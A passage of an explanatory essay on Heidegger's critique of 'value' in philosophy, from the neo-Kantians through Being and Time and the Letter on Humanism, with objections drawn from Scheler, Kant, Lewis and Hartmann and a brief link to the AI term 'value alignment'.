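# Heidegger's Rejection of "Value" and the Phrase "Value Alignment"

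## Heidegger, his main terms, and the rise of "value" in German philosophy

Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) was a German philosopher whose central question was what it means for anything to be. Many philosophers of his time traced everything that matters, including truth, beauty and moral goodness, back to "values". Heidegger argued against this way of talking from his lecture courses of 1919 to an open letter published in 1947. He thought that calling something a value degrades it, even when the speaker means to honour it, because doing so treats it as an object of human assessment.

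Heidegger was born in Messkirch and entered the University of Freiburg in 1909 to study Catholic theology. He then turned to mathematics and the sciences, and later to philosophy. In 1915 he completed his habilitation, the second dissertation that licenses a German academic to teach, under Heinrich Rickert, who led a school that had made value the central concept of philosophy. From 1919 he assisted Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology (the study of how things show themselves in experience). He is best known for *Being and Time* (1927), and in 1928 he took over the Freiburg chair that Rickert and then Husserl had held. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Martin Heidegger* traces his influence through Sartre, Arendt, Gadamer, Derrida and Foucault. It also records that he joined the Nazi Party in May 1933, while rector of his university, and remained a member until the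 regime fell.

### Being, objects and metaphysics

A being, in Heidegger's usage, is anything that is, such as a pen, a mountain, a number, a riot or a person. Being is what determines beings as the things they are, and so what people understand when a thing makes sense to them. It is not itself a being. A fountain pen, for example, is a being, and its being includes showing up as something to write with, in connection with paper, a desk and a chair. A chemist could look at the same pen and find a tube of resin and steel with a certain mass. The pen itself hasn't changed, but it now counts as real in a different sense. Heidegger calls the first way of being "availableness" ("readiness-to-hand" in older translations) and the second "occurrentness" ("presence-at-hand"). He thinks that people mostly meet things in the first way, and in the second when they merely look at a thing instead of using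 it, or when a tool breaks. He later named the distinction between being and beings "the ontological difference", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Martin Heidegger* point out.

Scholars disagree about what Heidegger means by "being." Hubert Dreyfus and Thomas Sheehan hold that he simply means the intelligibility of things. William Blattner objects that being is the set of standards a thing must meet to be a thing at all, and that our grasp of those standards is what makes things intelligible. Kris McDaniel notes that Heidegger allows that some things do not depend on us, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a thing has being only if we can make sense of it. The argument about value does not depend on settling this dispute, since all of these readings agree that being is neither a thing nor a grade that somebody gives.

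The next pair of terms is subject and object. Since Descartes, philosophers have often described the human being as a subject, a mind with its own contents, and everything else as objects. (The German word for object, *Gegenstand*, literally means what stands against.) Heidegger thinks this describes a special case as if it were the general one. On Dreyfus's account, someone who leaves a room by a familiar door does not experience the door at all; she is "simply pressing into the possibility of going out". If the door sticks, she steps back and becomes a subject examining an object with a width and a swollen frame. Heidegger criticizes objectification, which means taking something *only* as it stands before a subject who represents, measures or assesses it. He does not object to stepping back, which is how physics is done. Andrew J. Mitchell, in an essay on the *Letter on Humanism*, explains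 that for Heidegger a subject can relate to an object only within an openness in which things already appear, so the relation comes before the subject and object that philosophers start from. Heidegger therefore avoids the word "subject" for human beings and speaks of *Dasein*, "being-there".

"Metaphysics" is the hardest of Heidegger's terms because he uses an ordinary philosophical word in his own sense. Most philosophers use it to mean the study of the most general features of reality. The later Heidegger uses it to mean the whole Western tradition from Plato to Nietzsche, which he thinks is united by a question it fails to ask. For example, a Platonist sees a kitchen table as an imperfect copy of an ideal one, a medieval theologian as something that ultimately owes its existence to God, and a Cartesian as a piece of extended matter. Each explains what the table fundamentally is by tracing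 it to some highest or most basic reality. None asks how the table could show up as a table in the first place, before anyone had a theory of it. Heidegger calls this the question of being, and he calls the neglect of it "the forgetting of being". Joan Stambaugh, introducing her translation of Heidegger's *On Time and Being* (1977), explains that after *Being and Time* he stopped separating traditional metaphysics from a better ontology of his own. Metaphysics, ontology and theology became one thing for him, and he wanted to give it up rather than improve it. So when he attributes thinking in values to "metaphysics" in a text from the 1940s, he is criticizing it.

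### How "value" came into philosophy

In the eighteenth century "value" was mainly a word for goods and prices. Adam Smith, in 1776, distinguished a thing's value in use from its value in exchange. The moral sense had ancient precedents. Greek *axia* covered both price and worth, and Cicero reported the Stoic view that the value of the good differs in kind, not just in degree, from that of other desirable things. Kant used separate words for the two senses, saying that things have a price and persons have a worth or dignity (*Würde*). But nobody before the nineteenth century had made value the basic concept of a philosophy.

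According to Merz's history of European thought (1906), Johann Friedrich Herbart took an early step by placing the conception of value at the entry to practical philosophy and separating judgments about the value of things and actions from judgments about what is true. His successor in the Göttingen chair, Hermann Lotze (1817–1881), went much further. Lotze had degrees in both medicine and philosophy, and he had helped to discredit the "vital force" that physicians used to explain life. He accepted the mechanistic explanations that the sciences of his day were extending to more of the world every year, but he denied that they could ever establish what the world is worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Hermann Lotze* reports an argument he made against the scientific racism of his time. Even proof that one group of people descended from apes would not excuse cruelty towards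 them, he argued, because how we should treat people depends on what they are and not on what their ancestors were.

Lotze therefore described the world, in Merz's summary, as three intermingled regions of things, laws and values. If values are not things, it is unclear in what sense there are any. An answer can be drawn from the theory of validity in Lotze's *Logic* of 1874, where he wrote that things *are*, events *happen*, relations *obtain*, and true propositions *hold* (*gelten*). Pythagoras's theorem, for example, has no location or date of origin, but it holds whether or not anybody is thinking of it. Dewalque observes that much of Lotze's reception in German-language philosophy centred on this theory, which later writers made the subject of whole books. The claim in the *Logic* is about truths, and it was mainly the next generation that built a philosophy of values on it, though readers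 often reduce Lotze's view to the slogan that values do not exist but hold.

Wilhelm Windelband (1848–1915), who had studied with Lotze, defined philosophy in 1882 as a "critical science of universally valid values" (quoted in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Neo-Kantianism*, 2022). Neo-Kantianism, a movement to develop Kant's philosophy further, was dominant in German universities around 1900. Windelband held that natural scientists ask how people come to their beliefs and their moral and aesthetic judgments, while philosophers ask whether those beliefs and judgments are justified. He worried about relativism. Historians and psychologists had documented a great variety of customs and convictions, and he thought this variety would undermine every standard unless some values hold for everyone.

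Rickert (1863–1936), Windelband's student, turned the programme into a system, starting from knowledge rather than ethics. He argues that the question "Is this paper white?" and the judgment "This paper is white" contain the same ideas in the same combination, and that the judgment adds only a yes. Saying yes means taking a stand, so Rickert concludes that judging is itself an act of valuing, in which a person acknowledges something as true. To count as knowledge, the yes cannot be arbitrary. It must follow an "ought", which Rickert grounds in a value, truth, that holds whether or not anyone acknowledges it. On this view, all knowledge, including physics, rests on a value.

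Rickert then used values to distinguish the human sciences from the natural sciences. Natural scientists treat each thing as an instance of a general law, whereas historians study individual things. There are endlessly many of these, and most are of no interest, so historians need a way to select among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Heinrich Rickert* (2013) gives his example of a lump of coal and the Koh-i-noor diamond. Nothing is lost by splitting the coal, but the diamond ought to stay whole because it is what Rickert calls a "good", a piece of reality that stands in relation to a value. It concerns historians because people generally acknowledge that value, while a mineralogist can ignore the value and study the diamond as carbon. For Rickert, relating a thing to a value is different from valuing it, so historians need not approve of what they study. Two historians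 may disagree about whether Luther was a blessing or a misfortune for Germany, but neither can claim that he was unimportant.

Heidegger inherited this picture but rejected part of it, including the model of the diamond, in which a bare natural object comes first and a value is then added that makes it matter. Rickert's distinction between values and acts of valuing poses a harder problem for him. If values hold independently of anyone's valuing, it is not clear why talk of values should subordinate the world to the human subject, and Rickert would have denied that it does. Heidegger needed an argument that this independence is an illusion, and he eventually looked for one in Nietzsche.

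Heidegger also gave a historical explanation of why German philosophers turned to value, which his 1935 lectures, *Introduction to Metaphysics*, trace back to Plato. Once Plato had identified being with the idea, a model that actual things never quite match, being split into what merely is and what ought to be. Kant hardened the split by setting nature, as mathematical physics determines it, against the moral law, and Fichte made the opposition the framework of his system. During the nineteenth century nature in Kant's sense took precedence, the ought lost its basis, and philosophers turned to values to give it a new one. In his essay on Nietzsche, included in the English collection *The Question Concerning Technology and Other Essays*, Heidegger writes, "Value and the valuable become the positivistic substitute for the metaphysical." He means that people who accept that only science tells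 us what is look to values for the meaning they once found in God or in the order of the world. He adds that the more often people talked of values, the vaguer the concept became. This is a reasonably fair description of Lotze's motives, though Lotze would have said he was rescuing that meaning.

### The texts

Heidegger never wrote a book on value. His objections are scattered over almost thirty years, in these places:

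- **The lectures of 1919.** In a special semester for men returning from the war, Heidegger lectured on the idea of philosophy and the problem of worldviews. In the summer he followed this with a critical course on the philosophy of value, which takes in Windelband and Rickert.
- ***Being and Time* (1927).** He published only about a third of the book he had planned. It analyses human existence and contains short, dense objections to the notion that things get their significance from values that someone adds to them.
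- ***Introduction to Metaphysics* (1935).** This lecture course, which he printed in 1953, has the history of being and the ought that leads up to values.
- **The Nietzsche lectures (1936–40).** Over several courses Heidegger interpreted Nietzsche as the thinker who grounds all values in the will to power. They appeared as two volumes in 1961.
- **"The Age of the World Picture" (1938).** This lecture presents modern science as part of a wider change, in which the world becomes a picture that a subject sets before itself.
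- **"The Word of Nietzsche: 'God Is Dead'" (1943).** Here he condensed the Nietzsche lectures into an essay. It is the fullest account of what he thinks a value is.
- **The *Letter on Humanism* (written 1946, published 1947).** A few pages of it state the case against values most directly.

After Germany's defeat, the French military government barred Heidegger from teaching until 1949. Meanwhile, he was becoming famous in Paris through Jean-Paul Sartre. In October 1945 Sartre had given a popular lecture, "Existentialism Is a Humanism", in which he argued that existence comes before essence, meaning that human beings have no fixed nature, and that people have to invent values because there is no God to supply them. On 10 November 1946 the French philosopher Jean Beaufret sent Heidegger a list of questions, including what could still be made of the word "humanism". Heidegger answered in December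 and reworked his reply for print as the Letter. The 66-page text came out in Bern in 1947, in a volume that opened with a reprint of his much shorter essay on Plato's doctrine of truth.

The *Letter on "Humanism"* was his first publication since the war, and he had reasons beyond philosophy for writing it. Mitchell notes that it let him show his ties with French thinkers and quietly distance himself from a regime that everyone now condemned as inhuman. He also wanted to present his thought as continuous, and he cites *Being and Time* no fewer than thirty times, which is a reason to be a little wary of the Letter as a guide to what the earlier texts meant. Heidegger bluntly says that Sartre, by reversing the order of essence and existence, stays within metaphysics. His opposition to humanism is easy to misread. He denies that he is speaking up for the inhuman, and says he opposes humanism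 because it "does not set the *humanitas* of the human being high enough". He likewise claims that his attack on values defends what people want to protect when they call it a value.

In artificial intelligence, "value alignment" is the aim, or the problem, of making AI systems act according to human values. Heidegger never discussed it, so later readers have to connect it to his work. The phrase implies that what matters to people is a set of values they hold, an assumption he repeatedly attacked from 1919 onwards.

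## Heidegger's early argument that things matter before anyone assigns them a value

Heidegger first attacked this assumption in his course on the idea of philosophy, taught in the special semester of early 1919. Kockelmans, in *The Idea of Philosophy and the Problem of World Views*, describes the course as partly an effort to come to terms with Windelband and Rickert. They took facts from psychology about how people think and asked which forms of thinking are necessary for reaching truth. Heidegger replies that this is circular, because a philosopher can't pick out the necessary forms without already knowing what true thinking is, which is what they were trying to find out.

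He also doubts Rickert's claim that truth is a value. Someone who judges that two times two is four, or that Napoleon died on St Helena, takes the judgment as true without experiencing its truth as something precious. By contrast, when Heidegger comes into his study in the morning and is delighted to see the sun on his books, he does experience something of value, though without any sense that he ought to do anything. He calls this experience "worth-taking" (*Wertnehmen*) and separates it from declaring something to be a value, which he thinks is a later, theoretical act. So in 1919 he accepted that people experience worth directly, but objected to philosophers who start from declaring things to be values.

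### The lectern

Heidegger then asked his students what they saw when they came into the room and looked at the lectern. He says he sees it "in one fell swoop", as a little too high for him and with an annoying book lying on it. By his account, the students did not first see brown surfaces at right angles, then work out that these made a box, then a desk, and finally label it a lectern.

Heidegger argues that lecterns are meaningful to people outside universities too, and he imagines two visitors to the lecture room. A farmer from the Black Forest would see the place where the teacher stands. A man from Senegal, whom Heidegger describes in racist stereotypes (a hut, magic, flying arrows), might have no idea what the lectern was for. But he would still see it as something he didn't know what to do with, and Heidegger argues that this strangeness is itself a way of being meaningful. Heidegger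 is only guessing at what the Senegalese man would see. For the rest, he relies on his listeners to check the description against their own experience.

Heidegger admits that anyone can look at the lectern and attend only to the brown, but to do so she has to disregard everything that makes it a lectern. He lists the stages as lectern, box, brown colour, wood, thing. Each stage retains less of the original experience, a process he calls "de-vivification". An astronomer can study sunrise as a natural process that doesn't matter to him, while the chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone* greets the sun on the first morning after a battle that saved their city. Philosophers who try to rebuild the lectern from bare sensations have therefore started from a product of theory. In the English edition of the lectures, *Towards the Definition of Philosophy* (2000), he writes that the problem of how such bare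 material comes to us "is not genuine, but comes only from theory".

Heidegger sums up the lectern example with an invented verb, *es weltet* ("it worlds"). As in "it rains", no one does the worlding. The phrase means that a thing already makes sense among other things when we encounter it. He insists that this differs from *es wertet* ("it values"), seemingly because everything in one's surroundings "worlds", whether or not anyone values it. His list includes a notebook, a tram, the caretaker and a student fraternity. A student can recognize a blackboard as a blackboard without taking delight in it. If making sense were a kind of valuing, she would have to value everything she recognized. Heidegger says only that the connection between worlding and valuing leads into difficult problems, so the lectern example does not yet show that value depends on something more basic.

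### The argument of *Being and Time*

Eight years later, in *Being and Time*, Heidegger made the stronger claim, with a hammer as his example. A hammer is for hammering, hammering is for fastening something, and fastening is for protection against bad weather. The protection is for the sake of giving people shelter, and the chain ends there because shelter is a way for a human being to exist, not another tool. Heidegger calls the whole web of these relations "significance" and argues that it comes before any single item in it, as a workshop comes before the hammer. Being for hammering is therefore not a property of the hammer in the way its weight is.

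He sets this against a picture that he traces to Descartes. On that picture the world consists of extended matter, and qualities such as colour are at bottom quantitative changes in it. Further up come qualities that nobody can measure, such as beautiful, ugly, suitable and usable. Philosophers treat these as "value predicates" which, when added to a merely material thing, turn it into a good. Heidegger's argument against them, in sections 15 to 21 of the book, runs roughly as follows:

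1. People first meet things in use, as part of a web of other things and purposes.
2. A theorist who starts instead from bare objects, with properties such as size and weight, leaves this web out. To get the hammer back, she has to add value predicates.
3. What she adds is one more property of a bare object. The thing now has a weight and a usefulness, and both are simply there in it.
4. So the addition presupposes the bare object whose poverty it was supposed to make good, and it cannot explain how things matter.

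The argument depends mostly on the third step. If someone lists a hammer's features (a steel head, an ash handle, 600 grams) and adds "useful for driving nails" at the bottom, the longer list still presents the hammer as an object to inspect. Heidegger says that adding value predicates cannot tell us "anything at all new about the Being of goods", because the list has already determined what kind of thing the hammer is. The person making the list also had to know what a hammer was before she started, or she would not have known which predicate to add. Heidegger had made a similar complaint in 1919, when he said that theorists who take experience apart to explain it lose the thing they wanted to explain.

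A sceptic could also challenge the first step by saying that the carpenter sees a bare object first, but too quickly to notice. Heidegger argues in section 13 that bare looking is what remains when someone holds back from making and handling things, so it cannot be the foundation of those dealings.

An obvious reply to the third step is that something can depend on a thing without being stuck onto it. In Husserl's theory of "founding", one thing is founded on another if it can exist only in a whole together with it. A colour, for example, needs a surface, but it isn't a separate thing attached to that surface. Yáñez Baptista (2026), in *Sobre el rechazo heideggeriano de la axiología en Sein und Zeit*, a paper on Heidegger's rejection of value theory, points out that the Spanish philosophers José Ortega y Gasset and Manuel García Morente understood values in this way. He regrets that Heidegger,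 who asked what it could mean for values to "adhere" to things, never examined the theory properly. I think this criticism is fair, but founding only explains how values can belong to things. If a hammer's value is founded on a material thing, the material thing still comes first, and Heidegger was mainly objecting to that order.

### Scheler's rival view

Max Scheler (1874–1928), a phenomenologist from Munich, had already rejected that order while keeping the word "value". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Scheler* dates the two parts of his main work on ethics, *Formalism in Ethics and Non-Formal Ethics of Value*, to 1913 and 1916. For Scheler, a person grasps values by feeling, much as she grasps colours by seeing, and does not create them. Such feeling gives her knowledge of something other than her own state. *The Phenomenology of Value*, a chapter on Scheler's approach,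 explains that we are dimly aware of values in everyday feeling and preferring, and that they settle into predicates, obligations and moral rules only afterwards. Value predicates therefore come last in Scheler's account, whereas in the theory Heidegger attacks they are what makes things matter in the first place.

Scheler also denies that something must first be a bare thing before it can be a good. Yáñez Baptista sets out his distinction between three sorts of object:

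- A *Ding* is a neutral thing, such as a physicist studies.
- A *Gut*, or good, is a thing that a value holds together.
- A *Sache* is a thing as people deal with it in ordinary life, already useful or valuable in some way.

Scheler holds that people start with the *Sache*. They reach the neutral thing by ignoring the *Sache*'s value, and the good by ignoring its thinghood, so neither is the basis of the other. Yáñez Baptista illustrates the difference between thing and good with a painting by Caravaggio. As a physical thing, the painting has a smell, a thickness and a back. As a work of art, it includes only what carries its beauty, such as the contrast of light and dark on the front of the canvas.

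This view is very different from the theory Heidegger criticized, and the second step of his argument does not describe it. Yáñez Baptista concludes that Heidegger's case against the neo-Kantians leaves Scheler unrefuted, and that Heidegger misled readers by treating the two views as one. Scheler and Husserl had also denied that truth is a value. Husserl thought Windelband and Rickert had confused a broad sense of "value", in which any judgment can be correct or incorrect, with the narrower sense in which we feel the value of something. There was no hostility between Heidegger and Scheler to explain the omission. *Scheler's Critique of Heidegger's Fundamental Ontology* (2002) reports that Scheler thought *Being and Time* the most original work in the German philosophy of his day.

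In *Being and Time*, Heidegger credits Scheler with asking how acts of taking an interest are related to acts of representing something, but says that the foundations of such acts remain obscure. He could press this criticism in two ways. First, Scheler defines a *Sache* as a *Ding* in so far as it is valuable, and Yáñez Baptista accepts that a *Sache* keeps a neutral component, to which the value belongs only accidentally. Scheler may therefore still be relying on a bare object without value. Second, Heidegger asks what sort of being values have, and Scheler has to answer that question as much as Lotze does. The first objection does some damage to Scheler's account of everyday things, though not to his account of goods. The second shows at most that his theory is incomplete.

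Scheler and Heidegger are closest when they describe work. For Scheler, a painter's brushes and palette are useful for the picture he is making, and the beauty he hopes to achieve moves him to paint. This is close to Heidegger's example of the hammer and the shelter, but Scheler ends the chain of purposes with a value that the painter feels, while Heidegger ends it with a way in which a human being can exist. The hammer example doesn't favor either account, since both fit the observation that the carpenter never meets a bare lump of steel.

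### Whether the word is at fault

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that value is not a separate layer on top of things. A carpenter could agree and still call his plane valuable, meaning that it has a place in his work. To rule this out, Heidegger would have to show that anyone who uses the word "value" is committed to a picture of bare objects with value added, and he does not show this in sections 15 to 21. His own use of "worth-taking" in 1919 suggests that he once thought otherwise. He later argued that valuing makes things count only through the valuer, but that is a separate objection that needs its own defence.

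The word "value" is also hard to avoid. Yáñez Baptista quotes a commentary by García Norro, who describes what Heidegger calls anxiety as a mood in which a person's furniture and keepsakes suddenly seem to have no importance or value. Heidegger holds that nothing could threaten us unless we were open to it through a mood such as fear. Yáñez Baptista asks what being threatening is, if not a negative value of the thing feared. Heidegger could reply that "threatening" describes how the thing bears on someone's life, and that calling this a value explains nothing more. That seems right, but it would make the word unnecessary rather than harmful.

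The argument has two other limits. First, Heidegger infers what is basic from what people experience first, and a critic can accept his description of the experience but reject the inference. Someone may see that a face is friendly before she notices the shape of its mouth, although the mouth is part of what makes it look friendly. Heidegger would answer that he is describing what hammers are, not the order in which the mind processes them, but then the lectern example alone cannot show that he is right. Second, his examples are mostly tools. They make it plausible that usefulness does not have to be added to things, but they do little to show whether the wrongness of cruelty is also there before anyone judges it.

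### Norms in *Being and Time*

That gap has led scholars to ask whether the book has its own account of normativity, or how anything can count as right or wrong, better or worse. It clearly has one for tools. Heidegger says that a piece of equipment is always appropriate for some purposes and inappropriate for others, and a hammer can be too heavy for a job without anyone having given it a low value. It is harder to say whether the book has such an account for human life. Late in the book he criticizes value theorists, including those who wanted an ethics like Scheler's, for treating existence as a business to be managed, in which one realizes values or meets norms. He says that conscience gives no such practical instructions, but calls a person to take over her own existence.

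Wearing (2024), in *Thinking Against Humanism?*, notes that Heidegger usually disparages norms, associating them with "the one" (*das Man*), the anonymous public whose habits set what one does and doesn't do. But Wearing argues that this criticism itself depends on standards, because it describes ways of failing. Heidegger complains that "the one" takes away people's answerability for their own lives and covers things up while passing them off as familiar, and he says that someone who has escaped it sees more precisely what a situation allows. Wearing therefore thinks that hostility to public norms is compatible with an interest in normativity more broadly, and even calls for it. He adds that Heidegger might well have found the word "norm" as objectionable as "value".

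Yáñez Baptista is less satisfied. He asks how a person could tell whether a mood or a possibility is the right one if moods open up possibilities but grasp no values. He thinks Heidegger was so anxious to avoid a fixed catalogue of values that he risked leaving people without models or ideals. The two papers are partly compatible, because the standards Wearing finds mostly concern *how* someone lives, meaning whether she answers for her choices and sees her situation clearly. A person could meet them and still choose something terrible. On whether she could tell which mood or possibility is right, Yáñez Baptista has the stronger argument, at least for *Being and Time* (1927).

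## How calling something a value turns it into an object

In *Being and Time*, Heidegger showed at most that value is not an extra layer added to bare things. A carpenter could accept that and still call his plane valuable. Nineteen years later, in the *Letter on "Humanism"*, Heidegger objected to the word "value" itself. He claimed that calling a thing a value takes away its worth, even when the speaker means to praise it.

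### The passage

The published English translation is in the collection *Pathmarks*, where the argument and its lead-up are on pages 263 to 265. Heidegger starts with the misreadings he expects. He has spoken against humanism, so readers fear, in words that Wearing quotes, "a glorification of barbaric brutality". He has spoken against logic, so they expect him to give up rigorous thinking. He has spoken against values, so they conclude that for him nothing is worth anything. Heidegger thinks these readers all make the same mistake of hearing any objection to an idea as support for its opposite. A music teacher who objects to marking a child's singing out of ten is not saying that the child sings badly.

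He then names some of the things that people call values: culture, art, science, human dignity, the world and God. He does not think they are worthless. He thinks they have a worth that the word "value" hides. His reasons take up only a few sentences, and a reconstruction of them in steps looks like this:

1. To call a thing a value is to take it as something that people assess.
2. Whoever takes it that way admits it only as the object of that assessment.
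3. What a thing is goes beyond its being an object.
4. So whoever calls a thing a value takes away its worth.

The argument starts from assessment because the German word *Schätzung* can mean either holding someone in esteem or estimating what a repair will cost, and in both cases somebody has to do it. Heidegger had already criticized one kind of assessment in the first lines of the *Letter on "Humanism"*. People think of action only as causing an effect, he writes, and the "actuality of the effect is valued according to its utility." He contrasts this with accomplishing something, which for him means unfolding it into the fullness of what it already is.

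Heidegger claims that "what something is in its being is not exhausted by its being an object", in the translation that Mitchell gives. He supports this with the idea that things already appear in an openness before any subject confronts them. Near the start of the Letter, he compares judging thinking by its practical results to estimating a fish's powers by how long it can live on dry land. Someone who did this would get an accurate figure and learn almost nothing about the fish. But the example shows less than Heidegger needs, because the fault lies in the choice of dry land, and someone who watched the fish swim could assess it quite well.

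Heidegger's conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that a thing's worth (*Würde*) belongs to what it is of itself, beyond its being an object. Without this premise, someone could overlook a great deal about a thing and still get its worth right. Calling a cathedral a value doesn't damage the building, so he must mean that its worth no longer shows itself to people who talk this way. This is a serious loss for Heidegger because he is concerned throughout with how things show themselves.

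The passage makes a narrow claim and a much broader one, and Heidegger does not argue for the move from the first to the second. He begins with people who call something "a value". That noun puts honesty or art in a class with other values, which someone can then list and rank. He then says that every act of valuing, even a favourable one, is a "subjectivizing", which would include a father's valuing of his daughter. Valuing, he says, does not let things be, but lets them *gelten*, or count, only as the objects of its own activity. Lotze had used the same verb for truths, which hold whether or not anybody thinks of them. In Heidegger's sentence it means nearly the reverse, because the thing counts only as far as the valuer lets it.

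### God as the highest value

Heidegger's main example is the statement that God is the highest value. He calls it a degradation of what God is, although it sounds like high praise. Calling something the highest value requires a scale with other values below it. God then comes first on a list that might also include health and education, because someone has compared them. Believers at prayer are not reporting the result of a comparison. In a 1957 lecture, Heidegger similarly said that nobody can pray to the God of the philosophers, the cause that causes itself, or play music and dance before him.

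He adds that thinking in values "is the greatest blasphemy imaginable against Being", as Wearing quotes him. Even a pious person can blaspheme by speaking of God in terms that make God smaller, and Heidegger thinks the defenders of values do this. But he says "against Being", and elsewhere in the Letter he denies that being is God. Being is not a thing of any kind, so nobody can assess or rank it. Someone who thinks that to matter is to have a place on a scale of values therefore leaves no room for it. A reader who accepts the point about God can still find the phrase excessive, since it makes a mistaken way of thinking worse than any cruelty.

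Medieval theologians also ranked things and called God the highest good, so it isn't obvious why the modern phrase should be worse. Heidegger's answer can be pieced together from an appendix to "The Age of the World Picture", where he says that people in the Middle Ages lived within a ranked order of things that God had created and watched over. On that view creatures get their rank from God, whereas in the modern phrase God gets his rank from a scale that human beings apply. The example therefore assumes that the scale is a human one. Scheler, who put the holy at the top of his ranking of values, would have denied this, because he thought people discover the order of values rather than make it.

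### Needs turned into goals

The same appendix, which Heidegger wrote with the lecture in 1938 but did not read out, explains where he thinks the scale comes from. The "picture" in the lecture's title is the world as a structured whole that people can calculate and plan. In such a world, he argues, a thing counts as real only so far as it has a place in someone's representation of it. He says that the Greeks at the Olympic festivals could never have had "life-experiences", because someone who has them refers whatever happens back to his own life.

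In the appendix, Heidegger writes that when people make something an object of representation, it suffers a loss of being. They vaguely notice the loss and quickly make up for it by giving the object a value. Next they measure everything by its value, and then they make values themselves the goal of whatever they do. Because they understand this activity as culture, they speak of "cultural values". From there, he writes, it is only a step to turning values into objects in themselves.

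Heidegger defines value as "the objectification of needs as goals". Suppose the people of a town need somewhere quiet to walk. The council lists "recreation" as a goal, next to timber and drinking water, and gives the local forest a score for each. The need belonged to particular people, but the goal now looks like a fact about the forest, and the forest matters to the extent that it scores well. When the council later protects the forest's recreational value, it is protecting the townspeople's need in another form. The forest looks precious, but the council still treats it as an object, which is why Heidegger calls value a "threadbare disguise".

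"No one dies for mere values," Heidegger adds. A woman who runs back into a burning house does it for her child, and it would be odd to say she did it for the value of family. People do say that soldiers died for freedom, but he could reply that they died for a way of living together, and that others call it a value afterwards. This description seems right, but someone who acts for the sake of a child can also truly say that the child is valuable. The remark counts against replacing the things people care about with values.

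The appendix and the Letter don't fully agree. In the 1938 appendix, people first turn things into objects by representing them, then add value as a remedy that fails, whereas in the 1946 Letter the valuing itself turns things into objects. If the earlier account is right, people could give up the word "value" and the loss would remain. A phrase in the Letter can partly reconcile the two. Heidegger says that a thing is more than an object *especially* when its being an object takes the form of value. Valuing would then be the worst form of objectification, but not the only one.

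### Price and dignity

The contrast between value and worth recalls Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant writes there that everything in the realm of ends, his ideal community of persons under common moral laws, has either a price or a dignity. A thing has a price if something else can replace it as its equivalent, and a dignity if it has no equivalent. Skill and diligence at work have a market price because they serve general human needs, while wit and a lively imagination have a "fancy price" because people enjoy them. Keeping promises and acting kindly on principle have a dignity.

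Kant clarifies one part of Heidegger's charge. Weighing a person against other goods implies that enough of those goods would make up for losing that person. This is a mistake about the person, not just an impolite way of talking. It is easiest to see in a slave market, where buyers pay a price for someone who has no equivalent. Heidegger's objection to calling God the highest value has the same structure.

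But Kant describes dignity (*Würde*) as an inner value (*Wert*), while Heidegger sets the two terms against each other. Kant also says that respect is the only fitting expression for the assessment (*Schätzung*) that a rational being must give to what has dignity. So Kant believed that we can assess something as beyond all price without reducing it. If he is right, a person can assess something without admitting it only as the object of her assessment, and Heidegger's argument fails at that step.

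Kant and Heidegger also disagree about where dignity comes from. For Kant it comes from autonomy, the capacity of rational beings to give themselves the moral law. A Heideggerian would object that this still makes worth depend on a subject, even if that subject legislates rather than prefers. Heidegger says that human beings have dignity because being calls on them to guard its truth, and he writes in the *Letter on "Humanism"* that guiding them towards their essence is "to the honor of being" and not for their own sake. For Kant, by contrast, persons are ends in themselves and others must treat them so. Wearing finds it far from clear whether Heidegger would think the mere fact that someone is human bears on how to treat her. But Heidegger's notion extends to more things. For Kant a forest has only a price, however high, whereas Heidegger's complaint covers works of art and the world as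 well as persons.

### Whether people give worth by valuing or find it

Heidegger's argument depends mostly on the word "only" in his claim that valuing a thing admits it *only* as an object of valuing. A doctor who takes a patient's temperature treats the patient as something to measure without supposing that the patient is nothing more. Likewise, someone who values a thing takes it as an object of valuing, but not solely as that. To conclude that she admits it only as such an object, Heidegger has to assume that the thing has no standing for her apart from her valuing it.

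Valuing a thing does sometimes give it its worth. When a boy picks one pebble out of hundreds on a beach and makes it his treasure, he gives it whatever importance it has, and when he forgets it, it is a pebble like the rest. But people often say after a death that they had not known what they had. They mean that they failed to see something, not just that their preferences have changed. If all worth came from valuing, nobody could undervalue anything, because there would be nothing to get wrong. Someone who holds that view can answer that a mourner is merely comparing her old attitude with her new one, but this leaves out her regret that she fell short of what the dead person deserved.

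C. S. Lewis, the English literary scholar and Christian apologist, made a related point in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He was criticizing a school textbook in which two writers he calls Gaius and Titius told pupils that a man who calls a waterfall sublime is really talking about his own feelings. Lewis replies that the man cannot mean he has sublime feelings, because he feels veneration, which is humble and so almost the opposite of sublime. By the same reasoning, Lewis says, "You are contemptible" would mean "I have contemptible feelings".

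Lewis grants for the sake of argument that people may merely project sublimity onto waterfalls, so his reply doesn't prove that any waterfall is sublime. It still counts against Heidegger, whose claim is about what people take a thing to be when they value it. The man at the waterfall thinks it deserves his veneration, and so takes it to have a standing of its own.

Nicolai Hartmann (1882–1950), a German philosopher who built on Scheler's work, made the stronger claim that people can be right about what is valuable. In his *Ethics* (1926) he argues that values exist in themselves, much as mathematical objects do, and that people discover them. Just as not everyone can follow a proof, not everyone can see every value, and whole societies can be blind to one that others see clearly. Hartmann agrees that bread is good only *for* someone, because goods are good in relation to living beings. But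 he denies that bread is good because anyone thinks so, and a hungry person who thought it worthless would be mistaken. On his view, a thing's value can depend on human needs without depending on what people judge it to be worth. Heidegger blurs this distinction when he derives value from needs and then describes valuing as the subject's own doing.

In "Valuing" (2010), Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something is more than wanting it or judging it good. A person who values something believes that it is valuable, is open to emotions about it such as pride, worry or grief, and feels that it merits them. She also treats what happens to it as a reason to act. A person can therefore believe that something is valuable without valuing it, as many people do with opera. The idea that the thing merits a person's response is essential to Scheffler's account, and Heidegger leaves it out.

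Heidegger could reply that none of this is what he means by valuing. Early in the *Letter on "Humanism"*, he writes that to embrace a thing or a person in their essence "means to love them ...", and that favouring lets something be what it is rather than reducing it. So he might say that the man at the waterfall and the mourner are favouring, and that only people who rank, price or score are valuing. This would make his premise true by definition, but he would have to withdraw the claim that *every* valuing subjectivizes, because his definition would exclude most of what people ordinarily call valuing. He would be left with an objection to treating things as entries on a scale, which is narrower and much easier to defend.

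### Heidegger's reply to the defenders of objective values

Heidegger addresses people like Hartmann, who try to prove that values are objective, in only one sentence. He calls their effort bizarre and says they do not know what they are doing. He does not explain why, but his other texts suggest two explanations.

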